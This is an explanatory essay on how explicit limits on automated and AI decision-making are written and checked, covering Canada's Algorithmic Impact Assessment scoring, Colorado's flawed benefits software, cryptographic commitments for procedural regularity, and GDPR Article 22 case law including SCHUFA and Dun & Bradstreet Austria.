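# Explicit limits on AI decision-making and how outsiders can check them

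## What makes a limit explicit and open to inspection

Governments, regulators and companies that let AI systems make decisions usually write down some limits on what those systems may do, but some are easier to check than others. Two sensible people can visit the same office and disagree about whether it follows a limit like "use AI responsibly", and neither can show that the other is wrong. If the limit is "a person must make the final decision in every case scored above 50%", they can list the cases with scores above 50% and look in each file for a person's decision.

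An *explicit limit* is a written rule that states an observable condition and what must or must not happen when it holds. Public bodies have written such limits for benefits software, hiring tools, trading algorithms and self-driving cars, and AI developers have written them for their own most capable models. For a limit to work, it must be well worded, and someone must be able to find out whether the condition held and what people did about it, and to act if they did nothing.

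Suppose a benefits office has adopted the 50% sentence. Its software scores every application by the estimated risk that an automatic decision would be wrong. The sentence is a *rule* because it fixes its condition in advance, so a person must decide any application that scores 62%, whoever reads the file. "Staff must exercise appropriate oversight of the software" would be a *standard*, because someone has to judge later what was appropriate. The *threshold* is the point at which a rule's consequence takes effect. Here it is a number, but it can also be a described state, such as the impact levels that Canada's government assigns to its own systems by questionnaire. The *intervention* is the act that the rule requires at the threshold. In this office it is a decision by a caseworker, and elsewhere it can be a handover of control or a complete halt.

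A *log* is a record, made at the time, of what the system did and which rule or person allowed it. One line with the score, the hour and the caseworker's name might be enough. In an *audit*, someone who did not do the work checks it against the stated rule, using evidence that was not selected solely by the people who did. An examiner auditing an office could draw 200 files at random, for example, but could not rely only on 20 files that the manager sends over.

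The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the rule uses in place of the harm it is meant to prevent, which is refusing rent money to a family entitled to it. Proxies invite gaming. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of lenders, who cannot observe the risk of default and so compute it from credit history or income, which gives borrowers a reason to work on those inputs. The paper counts gaming among the reasons for keeping some decision rules secret, because the signs that trigger a tax inspection stop being useful once tax cheats know them. That argument seems weaker for limits on AI systems, because the party that gains from a score of 49% is often the organisation running the software, which saves a caseworker's time and already knows the threshold.

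### Rules and standards

Legal theorists often use driving to illustrate the difference between a rule, such as a limit of fifty miles an hour, and a standard, such as a duty to drive at a speed reasonable in the circumstances. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them as a question of cost and timing. With a rule, the lawmaker works out what careful conduct is once, before anyone acts. With a standard, every driver has to guess, and a court decides afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to follow and apply.

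In a simple comparison, let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule and *c* the extra cost of applying the standard to each case. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds *F*/*c*. If the rule costs $100,000 more to draft and saves $5 a case, it pays for itself after 20,000 cases, and software that handles claims for a whole state will pass that number quickly. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily learn what it requires of them.

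Rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. In the imaginary office, a file with a score of 51% goes to a caseworker even if only four dollars are at stake, while a file at 49% goes through without one even if a family's home depends on it. How badly a rule fits depends a good deal on how simple it is. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how precise a legal command is from when its content is decided. The office could set a lower threshold for housing claims and a higher one for small sums. That would still be a rule, and it would fit better, but it would take more work to write and give staff more chances to make mistakes.

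A standard such as "appropriate oversight" can be adapted to each case, but nobody knows for certain what it required until someone with authority has ruled. This is the main difficulty for an auditor, because she must decide what was appropriate before she can check for it, and the office can then dispute her criterion as well as her findings.

Software pushes agencies further towards rules. Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that a program fixes an outcome in advance for each set of facts, so an agency that automates a policy has chosen to govern by rules, perhaps only because rules are easy to automate. She would keep software out of decisions where the law provides that an official "may" act, or where people can plead circumstances that no programmer foresaw. The 50% sentence is a compromise of sorts, in which a rule determines which cases reach a person and the person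 then applies a standard. An auditor can check the routing fairly mechanically, but the quality of the person's judgement is much harder to check. Whether human reviewers catch a system's errors at all is an empirical question.

### Proving that one rule governed every case

Even if the office publishes its rule, an applicant can still wonder whether the office used it on her. She lacks assurance of what Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*, which means that the office applied the same procedure to her as to everyone else and did not design it to put her at a disadvantage. They break this into four properties. The office used the same rule for each decision. It fixed the rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew whom it would be deciding about. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision. If the decision involves chance, no interested party controls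 the random inputs.

Kroll's team reject full disclosure of a system's code and inputs as "a naive solution". The inputs are often private. Most people cannot read source code, and experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. In machine learning, the decision rule emerges from data, so the code reveals the learning method but not the rule. Full disclosure also does not prove that the disclosed program produced a given result.

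Their alternative begins with a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. In a common construction, the office takes the file *m* that contains its scoring program and threshold, adds a random key *r*, and computes a short string *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is a public function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The office publishes *c*, for instance in a newspaper, before it decides any cases. The string reveals nothing about the program. If an applicant later sues, the office gives *m* and *r* to the court, which repeats the calculation. A match proves that the office committed to this file when it published *c*, because finding a different file and key that produce the same string is computationally infeasible.

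A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The office commits to its policy, the inputs in one case and the outcome, and then proves that applying the policy to those inputs gives that outcome. Outsiders can verify this for every case without seeing the policy or anyone's private data. An ordinary log offers less assurance because someone with access can rewrite it. Random choices need a further safeguard, since the operator of a lottery could rerun the draw until a favoured name came up. Deriving every random choice from one recorded starting number that the operator cannot pick alone prevents this.

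Designers have to build these methods in from the start, and Kroll and colleagues concede that they can be inefficient for some applications. An office can also refuse to open its envelope, or claim to have lost the key. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what, though it could assume the worst. The proof also does not check whether the inputs are accurate. If a clerk typed in the wrong income, the proof would still show that the office correctly applied its policy to that income. In the imaginary office, it could show that every case above 50% went to a caseworker's queue, but hardly that the caseworker thought about it. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the article, adds that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code, so technical constraints on the decision process cannot guarantee its absence. Kroll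 and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity leaves open whether the rule is good policy.

### When the code departs from the rule

Such a proof also doesn't show whether the program matches the law. Colorado could have committed to a fixed version of its benefits software in advance, proved that every decision came from it, and still have consistently applied hundreds of wrong rules.

The Colorado Benefits Management System determined who received food stamps and Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Citron reports that programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule set income and asset limits that had no basis in law, and the system used them to refuse Medicaid to people with breast or cervical cancer. Newspapers reported the problem, and correcting it took two years. The system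 also asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. Other errors gave people benefits they did not qualify for, such as food stamps for students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. The system produced hundreds of thousands of erroneous decisions and calculations, even though caseworkers reviewed and finalised them.

Citron argues that programmers routinely change the substance of a rule when they translate it into code, usually unintentionally. The changed rule is in effect new policy for everyone the system affects, though the programmers have no authority to make policy and the public has no chance to comment on it. The statutes were public, but reading them would not have revealed the changes. Citron traced the errors through release notes, obtained after a freedom of information request, in which the programmers listed their corrections.

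In American law, due process includes giving people notice and a hearing before the state affects their important interests. Citron's *technological due process* is a set of substitutes for cases where software has made those protections ineffective. She argues that systems should keep audit trails that record the facts and the actual rule behind every "mini-decision", and who entered the facts. Independent policy experts should write hypothetical cases with known right answers, and agencies should run them through the system before launch, during implementation and after every policy change. Vendors should publish their source code.

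She and Kroll's team disagree on that last point, and the answer probably depends on the system. Colorado's eligibility rules were in decision tables, which a benefits lawyer might well have been able to check against the statute. A model that learned its rule from data has no comparable rules for her to read. Testing is useful for both kinds of system, but as Kroll and colleagues stress, it reveals little about inputs that nobody tried, even ones that differ only slightly from those tested. A small test can still expose a failure. When reviewers put six food stamp cases through Texas's automated benefits system in 2007, it got four wrong.

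### Seeing, checking and enforcing

People who ask for transparency often fail to distinguish *publication* from *testability*. Publication was not the problem in Colorado, since anyone could read the eligibility law. A rule is testable if someone can establish whether its condition held and whether the system responded as it should. Colorado's contractor could have run test cases for mistakes in policy but did not. Some published rules are untestable because of their wording. For example, an auditor cannot check the rule "a person must decide whenever the software is unsure" until someone defines "unsure".

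The software also kept no *records* of the facts and rules behind each decision, so a hearing officer with full power to decide a case afresh could not see the basis for the original decision. *Enforcement*, the power to act on a breach, was uneven. The federal government pursued Colorado over food stamps that the state had wrongly issued, and an appeals board set the sum at $10,864,345. Residents whose benefits the system had delayed, cut or stopped had a class action that was still pending when Citron wrote.

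In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) object that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The article lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. One is that disclosure can be disconnected from power. If the people who see a wrong cannot make anyone answer for it, the wrong continues. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that algorithms cannot be held to account without a critical audience.

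A published limit seems open to inspection only if somebody has the skill, the access and a reason to check it. The people a system makes decisions about are often poorly placed to do this. Each sees only one case, so they cannot detect a pattern across thousands, and people do not complain about errors in their own favour. Publication may not be necessary, since a court or regulator can check a rule kept secret from the public, though the public then has to trust the court or regulator.

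Five questions make it possible to compare limits as different as a benefits questionnaire and a safety threshold for a frontier AI model:

- **What triggers the rule?** The answer should be a condition that two people would read the same way. If it is a proxy, it matters who computes it and how far it can drift from the harm.
- **Who must act?** A named role with the authority to change the outcome is a stronger answer than "the organisation".
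- **What record does the action leave?** An outsider needs to be able to reconstruct the case from it, including which version of the rule applied, and the operator should not be able to rewrite it.
- **Who can check it?** An internal team, a paid auditor, a regulator and an affected person differ in what they can see, and in what they can do about a breach.
- **Who can change it?** Colorado's programmers changed the rules by accident. An organisation that sets its own threshold can also move it on purpose, perhaps just before a case would have crossed it.

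## Canada's scored questionnaire for government decisions

Canadian federal departments decide who gets employment insurance, who may visit the country and which drugs companies may sell. Since April 2020, a department that builds or buys new software to make or support such decisions has had to score it before using it, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. (The Secretariat is the staff of the cabinet committee that oversees how the government runs itself.) Officials score a planned system by answering a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Their answers earn points that place the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines how much the department must do before it switches the system on. At the upper two levels, a person must make the final decision in every case.

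The government launched the directive in March 2019 and has amended it three times since, according to the timeline in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. The latest amendments, of 24 June 2025, followed a fourth review and were meant to make systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, and to improve testing and monitoring.

### Which systems count

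The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but only when they make *administrative decisions*, meaning decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system falls under the directive if it contributes to such a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. Software that gives an officer a fraud score, a summary of an applicant's file or a recommendation is therefore covered. Europe's restriction is much narrower because it applies only to solely automated decisions. The directive also covers software that isn't AI, and pilots once their outputs affect real people.

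The directive doesn't cover several large areas of government. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of its own founding law, and so are the armed forces. National security systems are exempt too, although the Secretariat encourages departments to comply with as much of the directive as they safely can. Systems that predate April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Retraining a model doesn't count as a significant modification unless it significantly changes the system's analytical capabilities or functioning.

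The test of human judgement is probably the hardest part of the scope rules to apply. A system is in scope if it replaces or assists human judgement, but not if it only applies straightforward criteria already defined in a law or regulation. For example, the Secretariat exempts a system that restricts a programme to people aged 18 or over because the regulation says so. Sorting applications by province of residence is also exempt, but sorting them by complexity using criteria worked out by a machine is not.

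This makes sense if the danger lies in software exercising discretion. It fits less well with what Citron found in Colorado, where programmers introduced hundreds of errors while translating benefits law into code. Officials there could plausibly have argued that much of the software only applied eligibility criteria set by statute, and under the Canadian test that argument might have kept those parts out of the directive. The department itself decides whether a decision is administrative, and the Secretariat advises it to consult its lawyers if it isn't sure.

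### From answers to a level

The October 2025 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions that measure risk and 41 that measure mitigation, the steps a department has taken to manage the risk. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, most of them for the data the system uses (up to 55) and the impact of its decisions (up to 52). The rest are for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions are worth up to 75 points, with 10 for consulting people and 65 for measures such as data checks, audit trails, appeal routes and privacy protection.

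Let *R* be the risk points, which the Secretariat calls the raw impact score, and *M* the mitigation points. The final score is then:

- *R*, if *M* is below 60 (80% of 75)
- 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 60 or more

Dividing the result by 169 gives a percentage. Level I ("little to no" impact) runs from 0 to 25%, Level II ("moderate") from 26 to 50%, Level III ("high") from 51 to 75% and Level IV ("very high") from 76 to 100%.

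A system with a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, is at Level III. If the department also collects 60 mitigation points, it can deduct 15% from the raw score, which leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II. With 59 mitigation points the department would receive no deduction, and with 75 it would receive the same deduction as with 60.

The same thing happens to any system with a raw score from 87 to 99. A system with a raw score from 129 to 149 drops from Level IV to Level III. A system with the maximum raw score stays at Level IV whatever its mitigation score, because the deduction still leaves it with 85% of the maximum, which is within Level IV.

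Some features of this arithmetic look accidental. Because the measures other than consultation are worth 65 points, a department could consult nobody and still score above 60 points. The ranges are in whole percentages, so a score of 85 points, or 50.3%, falls between Level II and Level III unless it is rounded. The deduction also does not depend on which risks the mitigation addresses. A department can earn points for removing names from its data and use them to offset points it received because its decisions are hard to reverse.

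The Secretariat can also move the threshold. Suppose it added mitigation questions worth two more points, raising the maximum from 75 to 77. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the department in the example would need 62 points to get its deduction. With 60, its system would stay at 53% and Level III, although neither the system nor its safeguards had changed. An older edition of the Secretariat's tool had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that officials there describe the assessment as a work in progress. They have revised its criteria, requirements and scoring over the years. Revision is reasonable for a tool that is only a few years old, but levels are comparable only within the same edition. A published assessment keeps its level until the department completes a new one.

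### What a lower level saves

An appendix to the directive lists the duties for each level. The table shows four of them as they appear in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft circulated in November 2024, before the June 2025 amendments. The adopted text differs from the draft at least in its section numbers, so these are best read as proposed duties.

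| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person make the final decision? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peer reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Staff training | General | General | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

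For the system with 90 risk points, the deduction removes the requirement that a person make the final decision. At Level II, people only need to take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The number of peer reviewers stays the same.

Level III systems need approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, before they start. At Level II, approval moves down a rank to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. This may matter more than the difference in rank suggests, because the same assistant deputy minister is normally responsible for completing and approving the assessment. The person who approves a Level II score can therefore also approve the system, whereas Level III requires agreement from someone who doesn't run the programme.

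The draft is still stricter than the 2023 version of the directive, which did not require anyone in particular to approve a system at Level I or II. The requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV was already in the 2023 version and has changed little.

Letting mitigation reduce these duties gives departments a reason to introduce good records, tested data and an easy appeal route early, and a system with these safeguards is less likely to do lasting harm. But the formula makes different kinds of safeguards interchangeable, so a department can avoid the requirement to employ a caseworker partly by offering an appeal. A caseworker might prevent a bad decision, whereas an appeal helps only afterwards, and only if the person affected knows about it and has the time and energy to use it.

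### Who chooses the answers

Anyone can check the formula with a pocket calculator. The answers are another matter, because the team that wants the system supplies them.

Some of the questions are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information or who collected the training data, but many of the impact questions call for judgement. Under the wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials rate the effect a decision could have on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high", and describe how they arrived at the rating. They do the same for equality and dignity, health, and economic interests. The directive's descriptions of the levels offer little guidance. In the 2024 draft, for instance, a Level II decision is one with "moderate, likely reversible and short-term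 impacts".

In Kaplow's terms, the threshold is a rule, but the score compared with it comes partly from standards. Two honest teams could rate the same system differently, and a difference of a few points is enough to put it at different levels. A team that hopes to avoid Level III can do so without lying, by choosing "moderate" when it is torn between "moderate" and "high".

The instructions for missing information can also lower the score. If officials don't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells them to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that a risk nobody has looked into counts as a small one. Suppose the team in the example doesn't know the answers to a few risk questions that would have added six points in total. Its raw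 score is then 84 instead of 90, or 49.7%, which puts the system at Level II without any mitigation.

A team that investigates its system thoroughly can therefore get a higher score than a team that doesn't. The questionnaire limits this problem in a few places. For example, officials can answer that they are "unsure" whether their training data are representative or biased, but must then explain why. Most questions don't have this option.

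The Secretariat could have chosen the highest-scoring option as the default. Perhaps it wanted to avoid inflated scores early on, when a team has good reason not to know much. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and the second round is supposed to confirm that the results match the system they built. Several questions change tense between rounds, such as from whether the team will test the system on people with disabilities to whether it has done so. The second assessment should replace guesses and promises with facts, but the instruction about unknown answers applies to both rounds, even though not knowing is much harder to justify by launch.

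People outside the project team also look at the assessment. Privacy officials review it before publication, and the department must consult its lawyers about the project from the concept stage. The Secretariat's technology office oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions. Under the 2024 draft, peer reviewers would also examine the assessment and its supporting documents, whereas the 2023 version had them review only the system.

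That last change would be a real improvement, but the reviewers' independence is limited. The department picks them, and they can come from another government body or from a vendor it has hired. They must hold or be able to get a security clearance, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets the department decide whether a mix of education and experience can replace relevant work experience. The department can publish a plain-language summary instead of the review itself. These arrangements don't guarantee a full audit, which needs evidence that the audited party did not select alone.

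It is also unclear how good a department's work has to be. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had looked for a standard to meet but nobody had developed one (testimony on openparliament.ca). An auditor could confirm that a Level III system had a peer review, but would have no agreed way to judge the review's quality.

### What outsiders can see

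Departments must publish the final assessment on the Open Government Portal before the system goes into use. One example is the Government of Canada's 20-page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload. It gives a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a final score of 30, which put the tool at Level I. It also lists the duties that Level I carried under the rules at the time, which did not include peer review or notice to claimants.

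A reader of such a document can confirm that the department claimed no deduction and look for places where the written explanations don't support the scores. For example, she could object if a team rates the economic impact as minor but describes a tool that can delay someone's only income. She can't tell from the document whether the answers are true. Officials should be ready to provide documentary evidence "upon request", but the Secretariat doesn't specify who may request it.

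People inside government have better means of checking. Under both the 2023 version and the 2024 draft, departments that license proprietary software must make sure the government can access and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and can authorise outside parties to do so. The draft also requires departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and every case in which a person overrides the system. The override records would be particularly useful. If officers process 10,000 recommendations and never override one, either the software is extraordinarily good or the officers have stopped checking. The draft requires departments to keep these records and act on them, but not to publish them.

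The 2023 version required departments to release source code that the government owned, with exceptions for secret data and for material exempt from access-to-information law. The draft drops this duty and instead requires departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of a system's components. This gives up the public scrutiny Citron wanted, but it preserves the exact version that made a particular decision, which an auditor needs.

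### Visitor visas

The immigration department uses a tool to triage visitor visa applications, where decisions have high stakes for the applicants. Under the scheme, the department rated the tool as moderate impact, or Level II. The tool approves eligibility in routine cases without an officer and sends the other applications to officers, and only an officer can refuse an application.

The limit on refusals goes further than the directive, which does not require a person to make the final decision at Level II. It is a good example of an explicit limit because it specifies both the condition, a refusal, and the intervention, an officer's decision. An auditor with access to the files could list the refusals and look for the officer who made each one. The design protects applicants from the mistake they would fear most, a refusal that no person has considered. Any mistake the tool makes on its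 own is in the applicant's favour.

Sorting can harm applicants even when it doesn't refuse them. Of two people in similar circumstances, the one whose case the tool doesn't treat as routine may wait longer or face closer scrutiny. An officer might also draw conclusions about a case from the fact that it reached her desk. This is why the Secretariat's scope guide lists triage by machine-defined criteria among the activities the directive covers, even when officers make all the final decisions.

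The duty to explain decisions is poorly suited to this kind of harm. Under the 2024 draft, a department at Level II or above must give a client a detailed explanation whenever it denies a benefit or service. The explanation must include the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it, so a refused applicant would learn what part the software played. An applicant who waited for months and then got her visa would receive no such explanation, because she wasn't denied anything. She could read the general description of the system that the department must publish, but she couldn't learn from it how the tool had sorted her application or whether it sorts applicants from some countries differently.

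A higher rating, at Level III, would require a person to make the final decision, but it is unclear how much that would change, because eligibility is only one part of deciding on a visa. The department must also establish that the applicant is admissible to Canada. If "the final decision" means granting or refusing the visa, the tool could keep approving eligibility as an intermediate step, as long as an officer completed each case. If it means any finding that settles one of the questions, officers would have to take over the routine approvals, and the tool would lose most of its purpose. The scope guide treats an intermediate decision by a system, followed by an officer's final decision, as an ordinary form of partial automation, which suggests the first reading. An auditor would need this settled before she could check the rule.

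### How many systems have been assessed

By April 2024, four years after the directive became binding on new systems, departments had published 18 assessments. Critics took the small number as a sign that departments were ignoring the directive. The government replied that the directive does not cover many federal uses of AI. In November 2025, it published a register of 409 AI systems across the federal government.

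The figures 18 and 409 count different things, so their ratio of about 4% is not a compliance rate. The register lists AI systems, many of which have no role in administrative decisions. The Secretariat names spam filters and chatbots that direct people to government websites as examples of AI outside the directive. The directive also covers rule-based software that would not be listed as AI, and it excludes systems from before April 2020, research projects and some institutions, such as the tax agency. In addition, the two counts are 19 months apart.

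The right denominator for a compliance rate is the number of systems in use that the directive covers. Outsiders can't work out this number because each department decides whether its own systems are in scope, and the scope guide doesn't require it to publish a decision that a system is out of scope. When a system has no assessment on the portal, outsiders can't tell whether the department correctly decided that it didn't need one, wrongly decided this, or never considered the question. The government's reply may well be right about most of the missing assessments, but it doesn't allow anyone to check a particular one. Departments could fix this fairly easily by adding a line to each register entry saying whether the directive applies and why.

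The Secretariat has more information than the public does. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* records that participants complained of inconsistent consultation and irregular updates, and that the Secretariat undertook to check compliance with the transparency rules through its general framework for assessing how well departments are managed. The 2024 draft goes further by requiring the responsible official to approve a summary of how a system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would also publish an annual summary of what departments report. It would then learn about a system before the system affected anyone, provided the department had recognised that the directive applied.

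The consequences for a department that doesn't comply are less definite. Under the 2023 version, the Treasury Board could take any measure that it considered appropriate and that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows, which is a loose standard. The directive makes publication a condition of launch, but it doesn't provide for an automatic halt if a department launches without publishing. The 2024 draft has no section on consequences, although the powers in the Act don't depend on the directive mentioning them. Such directives are internal government instruments that generally lack the force of legislation, so someone who suspects that a department under-scored the system that handled her case may struggle to enforce the directive herself.

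## Europe's restriction on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts important decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. It has applied since May 2018 and, unlike Canada's directive, binds companies as well as public bodies. Someone who thinks an organisation has broken it can complain to a data protection authority, and can go to court if the authority rejects the complaint. Article 22 does not apply when a person takes part in the decision, and much of the argument about it is over how much that person has to do.

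### What the article restricts

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU listed three conditions that must all hold before Article 22 applies:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision is "based solely on automated processing". This includes *profiling*, which means using someone's data automatically to evaluate or predict things like her health, reliability or performance at work.
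- The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and online recruitment without human intervention as another.

If all three conditions hold, the organisation needs one of three exceptions. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that protects her rights, or based on her explicit consent. The Court read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The article's wording, a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, could also have meant that people have to object first.

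An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. The organisation must also tell people that it makes automated decisions, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences.

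### Why "solely" invites a token reviewer

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan application and nobody at the bank looks at it. The bank needs an exception and owes the applicant all of these safeguards. If an employee clicks "confirm" before the refusal goes out, the bank can argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. If that argument succeeds, the bank needs no exception and the applicant loses her Article 22 rights. The article doesn't say how much the employee has to do. Adding such a click achieves less in Canada, where the directive also covers software that only assists an officer.

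European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018, say that human review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines are influential but don't bind courts.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government technology office, points out that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also something the law can require an organisation to provide. A bank could therefore use a cursory review before the decision to avoid offering a proper one afterwards.

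The bank is also the first to judge whether its reviewer does enough. If it decides that she does, it doesn't have to tell applicants that Article 22 applies. Applicants then can't tell whether the bank has conscientious loan officers or has misclassified its software.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. Its software scores people by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. The score is the estimated probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets.

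SCHUFA also argued that it only sent information to its customers, and that they made the decision whether to sign a contract. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22.

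The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the protection if calculating the score didn't count as a decision. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would then have no duty to explain it. The bank might have that duty but generally didn't know how the score worked, so OQ wouldn't be able to get the explanation she had a right to from either of them.

The Court of Justice agreed, giving "decision" a broad meaning that can include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect on applicants was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The Court therefore ruled that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces such a score and the lender "draws strongly" on it. Treating the score as only a preparatory step would have made Article 22 easy to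 circumvent.

This ruling makes a token reviewer at the bank less useful, because the credit agency has already made the decision without human involvement. But it doesn't specify how much a bank employee must do for the bank's own decision not to count as solely automated.

The Court left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German law on credit scoring authorised the practice, and didn't itself declare SCHUFA's business unlawful. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because that law regulates the use of scores and not their production. If the German law were incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have been breaking the prohibition.

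### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court took the word "strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, observes that the Court also relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. In that description, lenders refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. That was enough, so the Court didn't have to decide where the threshold lies. Elsewhere in the judgment, it says that the score played a "determining role", which may be a stricter test. A bank that refuses 97% of applicants with low scores is probably covered, but it is hard to say whether a bank that refuses 70% is.

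The percentage of low scorers a bank refuses wouldn't show whether it relied on the score. A bank that ignores the score and checks every applicant's income and debts itself might still refuse 95% of low scorers, because people with low scores often have low incomes and large debts. Another bank might refuse 95% because its staff don't look beyond the score. To distinguish them, an inspector would have to find applicants with low scores but sound finances, or the reverse, and see whether the bank's decisions matched the scores or the finances.

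The test is also awkward for the credit agency, because it can't know its legal position without finding out how each lender uses its scores. If it sells the same score to a bank that follows it closely and to another that treats it as a minor factor, the agency seems to make a decision in the first case but not in the second.

### What an applicant can learn about a secret formula

Trade secrecy, which SCHUFA had claimed, was also at issue in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

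In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and its decision became final. The agency disclosed nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the new court appointed an expert, who said she should receive the data about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

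CK had good reason to want verification. According to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had refused her based on an assessment with the opposite result.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so an organisation can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person affected how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

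An applicant might learn from an explanation of this kind that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can understand it without knowing any statistics, and she can contest it if the agency has the wrong date for her move. An inspector can also test it by changing the date and running the program again to see whether the result changes. The applicant may not learn much about the rest of the formula, however, and she can't run the test herself.

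An organisation that says the information contains trade secrets must now hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much she may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The authority or court can see more than the applicant, but it still has to establish that the formula it receives is the one that produced her score. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose would help, although the ruling doesn't require them. Delay is also a problem, since the judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court first decided in CK's favour.

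### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

When Britain left the EU, it kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, explains that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively.

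Under the Act, organisations can now make solely automated decisions in most cases if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A restriction close to the old prohibition still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, and the Act bars solely automated decisions that rely on one particular legal ground for using data.

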